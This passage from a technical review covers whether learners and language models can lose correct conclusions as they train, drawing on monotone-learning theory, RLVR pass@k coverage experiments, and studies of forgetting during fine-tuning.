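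With two examples, there is an 18% chance that one is from the centre and the other from a corner. In that case, the two remaining corners are closer to the centre than to the sampled corner, so the rule wrongly gives them label 1, and its error is 60%. The expected error over all possible pairs is 19.8%. With three examples it is 18.7%, still higher than with one, and with four it falls to 16.5%.

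More sophisticated methods have the same problem. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, prove that various standard learners that minimise training error, including linear regression, can get worse with more data, whatever the sample size. Statisticians already knew that linear regression's error can peak when the number of examples is close to the number of adjustable parameters, but *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) points out that this peak cannot explain all the increases in error that Loog and colleagues found.

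Other methods improve steadily under suitable conditions. One is maximum likelihood, which fits a distribution by choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) covers the case where the data come from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread are unknown. It proves that each extra observation brings the fitted distribution closer to the true one on average, once there are enough observations for the expected discrepancy to be finite. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proofs, which settled a question that Viering, Mey and Loog raised in 2019. Each observation also helps less than the one before, so returns diminish here without Majumdar's assumption that a system keeps every solved task. The result requires the true distribution to be of the assumed kind, and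 earlier work showed that the error can rise with more data when it is not.

### A conjecture and its disproof

A rule that always answers 0 has an expected error that never rises with more data, but it also never learns. Theorists therefore also require universal consistency, which means that under any distribution of the data, the expected error approaches the lowest error any classifier could achieve. In their 1996 textbook, Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi called a rule "smart" if its expected error never rises under any distribution, and conjectured that no universally consistent rule is smart. This was plausible because a consistent rule must keep trying more complex hypotheses as data accumulate, and a more complex hypothesis may do worse at first.

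Pestov (2022) disproved the conjecture in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* by constructing such a rule. The rule divides the possible inputs into cells and labels each cell by majority vote among the examples in it. If the cells stay fixed, extra examples never raise the expected error. But a consistent rule must sometimes split cells, and splitting can raise the expected error.

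Suppose 20% of the points in the left half of a cell have label 1 and none in the right half do. The best prediction is 0 everywhere, with an error of 10%. A majority vote among three random examples from the whole cell has an expected error of 12.2%. If the rule splits the cell and holds a separate vote among three examples in each half, the expected error rises to 13.1%, even though the rule uses twice as many examples. Splitting doesn't help, because 0 is the best prediction in both halves, and it makes a mistaken majority more likely on the left.

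Pestov shows that this danger arises when nearly all the points in a cell have the same label. His rule therefore uses fresh examples to check that a cell's labels are mixed enough before splitting it, and gradually relaxes this requirement as data accumulate. The rule will still sometimes split a cell it shouldn't, but it keeps its previous hypothesis until enough data have arrived for the gain from larger votes to outweigh the expected harm. A cell whose points all have the same label never needs splitting, so the rule can still approach the lowest possible error.

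### Replacing the old model only after a test

Engineers could try to make any learner monotone by comparing each new model with the old one and keeping the better. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) proposes a version of this for classifiers. In each round, the algorithm sets aside some of the new data, trains a new model on the rest and all earlier data, and tests the old and new models on the examples it set aside. It switches only if a statistical test finds the new model significantly better. After the test, it can safely add those examples to the training data.

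If the test's false-positive rate is at most α, the algorithm has a probability of at least (1 − α)^n of getting through n rounds without switching to a worse model. With the usual α of 5% and 40 rounds, that guarantees only a 13% chance. Raising the guarantee to 95% would require an α of about 0.13%. With small test sets, however, a strict test may miss real improvements, and Viering and colleagues found that their algorithm could get stuck on an old model. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, fewer than 1% of its decisions raised the error, and its error rates remained competitive. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of the field, notes that the monotone version may learn more slowly and raises the question of whether this trade-off is unavoidable.

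A test of this kind cannot guarantee that the *expected* error never rises. Suppose the old model has an error of 10%, the new one has an error of 12%, and the test wrongly selects the new one 5% of the time. The expected error is then 10.1%. Any procedure that might ever switch models has this problem, since a finite test can always select the wrong model.

Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, solved this by deliberately making the models slightly worse. Suppose there are two labels and the procedure initially flips 4% of the old model's answers at random, which raises its error from 10% to 13.2%. When more data arrive, the procedure runs its test and also reduces the flips to 2%. The old model's error is now 11.6%, and suppose the new model's is 13.5%. Even with a 5% chance of choosing the wrong model, the expected error is 11.7%, well below 13.2%, because reducing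 the flips lowers the error by more than the risk of a mistaken switch raises it.

Random flips make a model worse only if it is right more than half the time, so the procedure first compares each model with its exact opposite and keeps whichever does better on a sample. Bousquet and colleagues prove that, with suitable amounts of noise and data, this approach makes any classification learner monotone in expected error, for any finite number of labels. Applying it to a universally consistent learner is another way to disprove the 1996 conjecture.

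Apart from a term that shrinks as data accumulate, the new learner's error after m examples is no higher than the original's after some number of examples between roughly m/30 and m. In the worst case, a developer who wants the guarantee might need about thirty times as much data to match the original learner.

### Losses behind a falling average

A learner can lose correct conclusions even when its expected error never rises. If 30% of the points in a single cell have label 1, the correct conclusion is to predict 0. When the number of voting examples goes from three to five, the expected error falls from 38.6% to 36.5%. The two extra examples turn a wrong majority into a right one in 9.3% of cases, but they turn a right majority into a wrong one in 4.0% of cases. In those 4.0%, the learner's error rises from 30% to 70%.

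Viering and colleagues' method addresses this problem because its guarantee applies to a single sequence of models, not just to the average over many. It still compares only overall error rates, so a new model can pass the test and fail on inputs that the old one handled correctly. Bousquet and colleagues' method can lose correct answers even when the model stays the same, because a random flip may make any correct answer wrong.

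All these results concern idealised learners. In Gold's theorems, a learner has unlimited data and is U-shaped if it gives up a correct hypothesis on even one ordering of the data for one set in the class. The theorems prove that losses are sometimes unavoidable, but they don't estimate how often a real system loses something. The guarantees for statistical learners assume that the training examples are drawn at random from the distribution the learner will be tested on. But developers often select their data, and fine-tuning uses a deliberately narrow set, which can make a language model forget what it knew.

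Two recent papers study a form of this problem in which all the extra data are correct. In *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (2026), an adversary looks at a random sample and adds correctly labelled examples of its choice, and the learner isn't told which ones it added. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) finds that the standard techniques of learning theory cannot show that such additions are harmless. The additions can harm the nearest-neighbour rule. In the triangle example, a learner that has seen one corner has an error of 10%, and a single correctly labelled example from the centre raises it to 60%.

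## Experiments with reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

Researchers can study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to find out how often a real system loses correct conclusions as it improves, because RLVR raises a language model's accuracy and they can still run the version from before the training. On the same mathematics or programming problems, the trained version usually solves more on the first attempt, but the earlier version often solves more when both get hundreds of attempts per problem.

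Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They disagree partly about whether training lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, and partly about whether it makes the model lose the ability to solve others. Only such losses can refute the monotonicity assumption, but many studies report just the net change.

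### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and compared them with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem, using the same prompts and settings before and after training. The six problem sets ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics.

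The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them on all six problem sets. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The curves also crossed on programming problems and on mathematics problems with pictures, although the starting models there had already had some fine-tuning. Training can raise accuracy while lowering coverage if it makes common successes more reliable and rare ones rarer, as in the earlier toy case of two models and three problems.

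Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

This run used GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. Five other algorithms produced pass@256 scores between 67.0% and 69.7%, some of them slightly above the base model's. The size of the decline therefore depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

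These are net figures, but Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved in two small sets. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 19 of the 23 that the base model had solved, plus one that it had not. The researchers conclude that current RLVR makes a model's existing solutions more reliable without adding fundamentally new ones.

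### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a mathematics problem as solved if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is wrong. With enough attempts, a model that varies its guesses will get many short numerical answers right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* illustrates this with a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Random guessing among those 30 has a 99.98% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts. The base model's lead at large k might therefore reflect more varied guessing rather than better reasoning.

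The paper proposes another measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the attempts are correct. At τ = 0.2, for instance, a problem counts only if the model solves it in at least a fifth of its attempts. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

For k = 1, every threshold has the same weight. For k = 256, the weighted average threshold is about 0.4%, so the score mostly reflects whether the model ever succeeds.

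On a harder version of the probability problems, the base model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its score had dropped sharply by the time the threshold reached 2.5%. Across five kinds of problem, it covered an average of 15% of problems at τ = 0.2 and 1% at τ = 0.8. After GRPO training, the averages were 23% and 12%.

RLVR thus increases the number of problems that a model solves reliably. But Cover@τ is also an average, so it can rise even if the model stops reliably solving some problems.

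Yue and colleagues also checked for lucky guesses by reading the models' reasoning on the hardest school arithmetic problems that each had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On the hardest AIME problems, excluding those that were easy to guess, the base model had at least one sound solution for five out of six (leaving out one ambiguous case) and the trained model for four out of six. Guessing therefore seems to explain few of the base model's successes, though the samples are small.

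Wen and colleagues (2025) built the same idea into a measure called CoT-pass@k, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. This measure counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both correct reasoning and a correct answer. According to *Beyond Pass@k*, Wen and colleagues argue that the apparent decline after RLVR is an artefact of ordinary pass@k.

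Lucky numerical answers cannot explain the results on programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) trained a small coding model with GRPO and tested it on basic programming problems. Its pass@1 rose from 42.3% to 56.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 91.5% to 85.6%.

### Problems kept, gained and lost

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, matched the successes of trained and starting models problem by problem. The October 2026 version of the paper covers eight trained models. For most of them, the researchers drew between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, on mathematics, science, programming, logic puzzles and factual questions. Four of the models illustrate the range of results:

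| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 6.8% of the problems that its starting model had solved, and the Nemotron model lost 0.9%. All eight models lost more problems than they gained.

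Random sampling accounts for some of these changes, but if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. A split at least as uneven as Nemotron's 23 to 8 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as ProRL's 175 to 48 would almost never occur. A split at least as uneven as the Phi-4 model's 23 to 16 would occur about a third of the time, so chance could explain that result.

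Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Their method, ProRL, penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically updates that copy, which helps the model keep exploring over a long training run. They also argue that RLVR adds little mainly where the base model is already well trained, and can add much more elsewhere.

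The problem-by-problem counts partly support them. Of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, version 1 of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. Wu and colleagues suggest that training may have helped it combine steps that the starting model could already do separately. Training may also have taught it to write answers in the required format. ProRL had trained on puzzles from the same collection, whereas its starting model often used other formats, which the researchers converted before marking.

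On other puzzles, ProRL's lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. In one kind, the task is to count the legs in a group of animals. With one attempt per problem, ProRL solved 28% of these and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and its starting model 40%. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, by contrast, ProRL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, and both models solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, so training caused no losses.

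A total score can also stay the same when the set of solved problems changes. The starting model for a 7-billion-weight Nemotron model solved 12 of 50 language problems (24%). After RLVR, the model still solved 12, but it no longer solved two of the original problems and had gained two others.

Gains can also be temporary. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it with 256 attempts per problem. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, at step 150 it solved three that the starting model had missed, but at step 180 it solved no such problems. With so few problems, chance may have played a part. On a much larger set of olympiad problems, the number gained fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. A threshold-crossing argument about one of those three AIME problems would have looked correct at step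 150 and failed at step 180.

### Zero successes and zero probability

A loss in these experiments means that the trained model failed in all of a certain number of attempts. Its probability of success may still be above zero. A model that succeeds 0.3% of the time will fail 1,024 times in a row in about 5% of cases, so 1,024 failures show only that the success rate is probably below 0.3%. With 8,192 failures, it is probably below 0.04%.

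Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability above zero, so every finite solution has one too. The sampling software can still rule a solution out. In their experiments and those of Yue and colleagues, it discarded the least likely options at each step, up to a total of 5% of the probability, so a solution that needed one of those options could never appear.

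Yue and colleagues tested whether more random sampling would let the trained model solve the lost problems again. They made its choices as unpredictable, on average, as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better at large k but still did worse than the base model, so its reduced variety explains only part of the decline.

The monotonicity assumption concerns what a system can conclude within a stated budget, so a real drop in coverage at 1,024 attempts refutes it for that budget. If the budget were unlimited and the software discarded nothing, any language model would eventually produce every possible text. The assumption would then be true but useless, because the trained model would eventually solve every problem that the base model could, and so would a very weak model.

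Most of these losses also concern derivable conclusions rather than endorsed ones, so they mainly affect people who can draw many samples and recognise a correct one. These people may get results from the base model that they cannot get from the trained one, and safety tests that examine only the trained model could miss those results.

### How training can lose a rare solution

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, explains the losses by the small number of attempts that training uses. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The algorithm then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

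advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem provides no information about which attempts to prefer.

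Suppose that a correct route to the answer has probability w. A group of G attempts misses it with probability

(1 − w)^G.

For w = 0.1 and G = 8, the chance that none of the attempts is correct is 43%, so training will soon find the route and reinforce it. For w = 0.01, the chance is 92%. If the problem comes up ten times in training and w stays the same, there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 attempts is correct.

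But w may change, because training on other problems updates the same weights. Zhou argues that these updates concentrate the model's probability on its usual approaches, which makes rare routes rarer. If w falls from 0.01 to 0.001, a group of eight attempts misses the route more than 99% of the time, and the chance of finding it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%. Each decline makes training less likely to find the route in time to reverse the trend.

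This loss can occur even if the algorithm never rewards wrong answers. Zhou shows that if training could average over all possible attempts, it would raise the probability of the correct route however small w was. On this account, the loss comes from small groups of attempts combined with updates from other problems. It should therefore mainly affect problems that the base model solves rarely, but often enough for repeated sampling to succeed.

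The proposed fix is meant to identify these problems in advance. For each training problem, it draws eight attempts from an unchanged copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, training proceeds as usual. If all eight fail, the algorithm ignores the rewards for that problem and instead penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. With eight attempts, this protects about 70% of the training problems.

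The reported results are good. On the olympiad-level test problems, averaged over three training runs, they were:

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with the fix | 29.0% | 73.0% |

In single runs, simply leaving the protected problems out of training gave a pass@256 of 70.5%, compared with 73.2% for the full method, so the penalty seems to help.

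However, there are problems with the data. On two sets of problems, the scores of the base model and one ordinary GRPO run match, to the decimal point, those published by Yue and colleagues. Yet the published GRPO scores came after 150 training steps, and Zhou describes a run of 1,000. The counts of lost problems are also inconsistent, with an average of 654 losses after ordinary GRPO among the problems that the base model rarely solves, but only 201 among all problems. The evidence that the fix works depends on these figures, though the calculation of (1 − w)^G does not.

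Zhou also didn't track rare solutions during training to see whether they disappeared as the theory describes. Kim and colleagues did track the probability of some rare correct solutions, and found that ordinary GRPO preserved less of that probability than their method did.

### Interference between problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, examine how training on one problem can make solutions to another less likely. Suppose the algorithm makes a small update based on an attempt with advantage A. For a solution to a different problem,

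change in log-probability ≈ η · K · A,

where η is the size of the training step. K measures how similarly the two texts depend on the model's weights. If K is positive, an update that makes one text more likely also makes the other more likely.

This can harm a correct solution in two ways. If K is positive, penalising a wrong attempt at one problem also makes similar-looking correct solutions to other problems less likely. If K is negative, rewarding a correct attempt has the same effect. The researchers call this "negative interference".

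The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems, and tracked the probability of correct solutions that the base model had written. These solutions became less likely as training progressed. After about 300 steps, average pass@256 had fallen below the base model's, even though average accuracy kept rising. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, stronger interference was correlated with larger falls in pass@128, though this doesn't prove that interference caused the falls.

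RLVR can make a model lose a useful method. The Qwen2.5 mathematics models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems at first, and RLVR gradually made the models stop using code. Code had been more accurate on the Minerva test problems, which are of a different kind, so the models got worse at the problems they had solved with code.

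This account in a sense completes Zhou's. The calculation of (1 − w)^G explains why training may fail to reinforce a rare solution, and interference explains why the solution also becomes rarer. But the two papers propose nearly opposite remedies. Zhou stops rewarding the model on problems that the base model rarely solves, while Nguyen and colleagues train only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong, so that easy problems cannot dominate.

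Their method, SELF, also penalises the model for making the base model's solutions less likely. On Minerva, it gave these pass@256 scores:

| Model | Base | Ordinary GRPO | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.7% | 65.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66.9% | 60.7% | 71.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.3% | 50.7% | 57.4% |

SELF did better than ordinary GRPO in all three cases but did not bring the smallest model back to its starting level. SELF's single-attempt accuracy was close to GRPO's.

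Both remedies penalise departures from the base model, but they measure those departures differently. Zhou's penalty uses attempts by the current model, so it misses any route that the current model has stopped taking. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this makes such penalties fail, and they use solutions by the base model instead. An experiment by Yue and colleagues supports their argument. Adding a weak penalty of Zhou's kind left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Zhou accepts the limitation but applies the penalty from the beginning, while the rare routes still appear.

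### Training that reaches new problems

If a model never solves a problem during training, GRPO has no correct attempt to reinforce. One remedy is to supply solutions from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the written reasoning of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. It did better than its base model at every number of attempts.

Wu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training the same starting model on the same problems in two ways. One was supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, and the other was DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. With one attempt per problem on Minerva, DAPO solved 40.8% and supervised training solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, supervised training solved 66.9% and DAPO solved 55.2%. On 675 olympiad problems with 256 attempts each, supervised training gained 49 problems and lost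 25 compared with the starting model, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. Supervised training therefore produced a net gain, but it still lost some problems the starting model could solve.

Reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve new problems if the model gets some help first. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, developed a three-stage training cycle. They first sample up to 256 attempts per problem to find out which problems the model solves easily, rarely or not at all. They then train it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, ten that it rarely solves and ten that are just out of reach. In the third stage, they run ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and then they repeat the cycle.

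After three cycles, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but its effects varied widely. It raised a Qwen3 model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% without help from a teacher, but lowered a Llama 3.1 model's pass@256 on a larger set of problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. So neither the finding that RLVR adds little nor the finding that it does little harm holds for every model.

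The problem counts for the curriculum method also include losses. The five base models failed on 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed on it. After training, the models solved 226 of these, leaving 312. But Cai and colleagues report 350 unsolved problems after training, so the models must have failed on 38 that they had solved before. The exact numbers are uncertain because the counts don't fully match the published scores. For one model, the paper gives 86 unsolved problems before training, while the model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

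Kim and colleagues try to reduce losses without a teacher by looking for settings of the weights where small changes do little harm. At regular intervals, their method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most worsens the training score, works out the next update there, and applies that update to the original weights. According to their analysis, this slows the crowding out of rarer correct solutions by the most likely ones.

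The tests used a small Qwen2.5 model and averaged the results over five sets of mathematics problems. After ordinary GRPO, the model lost the ability to solve 6.3% of all the problems and gained the ability to solve 5.4%, so it could solve slightly fewer than before. With the new method, it lost 2.8% and gained 6.3%. Its total coverage rose, but it still lost about one in 23 of the problems that the base model had solved.

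## Experiments on what fine-tuning makes models forget

Most solutions that models lost through RLVR were ones the base model rarely found. Fine-tuning can also make a model fail on questions it used to answer correctly at the first attempt, often in subjects unrelated to the new training. Harmon and colleagues counted such losses question by question for nearly 30 models, comparing each with a version from before the training step under study.

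### Counting answers lost and gained

The models answered multiple-choice questions from 12 public benchmarks, which cover nearly 100 subjects. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then chose an option. Base models also received a few worked examples to show the required format.

To estimate how many losses to subtract for lucky guesses, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of k options at random. If its accuracy is a, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1), because guessing produces one right answer for every k − 1 wrong ones. Multiplying this by the new model's error rate, 1 − a′, gives

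chance losses = (1 − a)(1 − a′)/(k − 1).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. The old model got 6.7% of the questions (20%/3) right by luck, and the new model gets 30% wrong, so chance accounts for losses on 2% of the questions (6.7% × 30%). If 10% of the answers went from right to wrong, the other 8% are real losses. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.) The formula for gains subtracts the same 2%, so the correction doesn't affect the net change.

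The correction is probably too small. It treats the new model's errors as independent of the old model's guesses, although two versions of a model usually lack much of the same knowledge. If an unchanged model takes a test of four-option questions twice and scores 80% each time, it guesses on 26.7% of them. A quarter of those guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of these are wrong the second time, so 5% of all questions look like losses. The formula subtracts only 1.3%. At other accuracies, the shortfall can reach 4.7 percentage points. But real models don't guess entirely at random, and INTELLECT-2, which its training seems to have changed very little, showed losses of only 1.3% after the correction. Noise could therefore explain many of the small losses in the study, but not the large ones.

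These are some of the overall results, as percentages of all questions after the correction:

| Further training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
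| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 50.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, little data | s1.1-7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, much data | OpenThinker3-7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning about mathematics, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

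Instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests, produced more gains than losses in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama models, but more losses than gains in all four Qwen2.5 coding models. Most of the models trained to reason gained more than they lost, while specialised pretraining produced more losses than gains. Training on large amounts of reasoning data had effects ranging from almost no change to the loss of about half of what the model had known, and the researchers found no single factor that explained the differences. Models trained on a narrow range of data tended to do worse. Gains and losses can nearly cancel out in a net score. Instruction tuning of the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model produced losses of 8.0% and gains of 8.9%, which changed the score by less than one point.

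The losses were uneven across subjects. R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost 29.0% and gained 2.8% in the category that Harmon and colleagues call "culture", but lost 3.3% and gained 35.0% in mathematics. Instruction tuning of the same base model had a similar but weaker effect. General knowledge also had larger losses than most subjects. The contrast with mathematics may not hold for cultural knowledge in general, because the culture category contains only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, and the researchers grouped tests that showed similar trends.

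Larger models forgot less of what they knew. After instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights lost 17%, 14%, 11% and 9% of the answers they had known, respectively. After extra pretraining on code, the loss fell from 13% to 9% as model size increased. Averaging a model's weights from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting. One averaged model kept repeating words and often gave no final answer.

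### How fine-tuning introduces errors

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct was an exception among the models trained from a base model to reason. It lost over 40% of its earlier knowledge, with heavy losses in every category. The researchers read its answers and found that it often failed to follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages, so many of its losses came from not giving a usable answer.

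Other models answered in formats they had learned in training, even when the task called for a different one. The Nemotron models, trained to reason about code, often put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the question asked for the letter of an option. OpenMath2 lost 17.1% even in mathematics, more than half of what it could have lost. It probably had not forgotten the mathematics, since that was what it had trained on. When researchers tested coding models without worked examples in the prompt, the models appeared to forget a great deal, partly because they put their answers inside code. The losses were much smaller when the prompt included examples.

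Fine-tuning can also change the answers themselves, because training on new examples adjusts weights that old answers depend on. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the damage to "confident conflicts", places in the training text where the model assigns high probability to one word and the example contains another. Correcting a confident prediction requires a large change to the weights, which can disrupt other answers. Excluding these words from training nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks. However, when the model's confident prediction is false, this method also excludes the words that would have corrected it.

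A third source of error is training on facts the model did not know. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, varied the proportion of such facts in the fine-tuning examples. The models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and their tendency to invent false answers rose linearly as they learned more of the unfamiliar facts. One proposed reason is that these examples teach a model to give confident answers that its existing knowledge does not support.

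*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises later work that offers more specific explanations. A 2024 study found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its training data. A 2025 study found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. For example, a model that learns that a fictional person was born in Lisbon may become more likely to give Lisbon as someone else's birthplace. It can then lose a correct answer about the second person even though every example in its training was true.

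### Answers that come and go during training

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning misses answers that appear and disappear in between. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the weights, while training each of three Qwen2.5 models. They trained each model separately by GRPO and by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model. They use "temporal forgetting" to describe cases where an earlier checkpoint answers a question correctly and the final one gets it wrong. The models always chose the most probable next piece of text, so random sampling did not cause the changes.

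After GRPO, the final version of the general 7-billion-weight model solved 39.7% of a set of olympiad problems, but 58.7% of the problems were solved by at least one checkpoint. The difference, 19.0% of the problems, is the amount of temporal forgetting. Across the three models and two kinds of training, it ranged from 15.0% to 19.0% on the olympiad problems, from 6.4% to 29.8% on another mathematics benchmark, and from 38.9% to 56.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of the final model's errors, but by the paper's definition they are shares of all the questions. The 19.0% of olympiad problems amounts to 32% of the final model's errors.

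The GPQA figures are probably weak evidence of forgetting, because the questions have four options. A model that guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 90% of the questions and right at the end on 25%. That would count as 65% temporal forgetting, more than any model showed. The olympiad figures are harder to explain by luck, but they also depend on the number of checkpoints, since each extra one gives the model another chance to be right.

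Li and colleagues then used the old checkpoints to recover lost answers. Instead of drawing all k attempts from the final model, they divided them among several checkpoints. If checkpoint j solves a problem with probability r_j and makes k_j attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − r₁)^k₁ × (1 − r₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − r_t)^k_t.

Spreading 64 attempts over eight checkpoints raised coverage by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, 13 on a set of easier competition problems and 4 on the 2025 AIME. On the 2024 problems, five attempts spread over the checkpoints did as well as 64 from the final model alone. When the system's final answer was the most common one among the 64 attempts, accuracy also rose by more than 7 points on all three sets.

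Like running an old prover beside a new one, this takes attempts away from the latest version. Suppose the final model solves a problem 2% of the time and no other checkpoint ever solves it. The final model would have a 73% chance of solving it with all 64 attempts, but only a 15% chance with its share of eight. If instead one earlier checkpoint solves a problem 10% of the time and the final model never does, eight attempts from that checkpoint have a 57% chance of success. The improvements show that gains on the second kind of problem outweighed losses on the first in these tests, but with a fixed number of attempts, the combined system is not guaranteed to solve everything the final model could.

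### Erased or only harder to bring out

We cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether fine-tuning erased the relevant knowledge or only made it harder to elicit. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued for the second possibility in 2024. In Harmon and colleagues' summary of their account, fine-tuning distorts the model's inference about which task it faces but leaves the underlying abilities intact, so a different prompt can elicit them.

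In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts so that they could control exactly what a model knew. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

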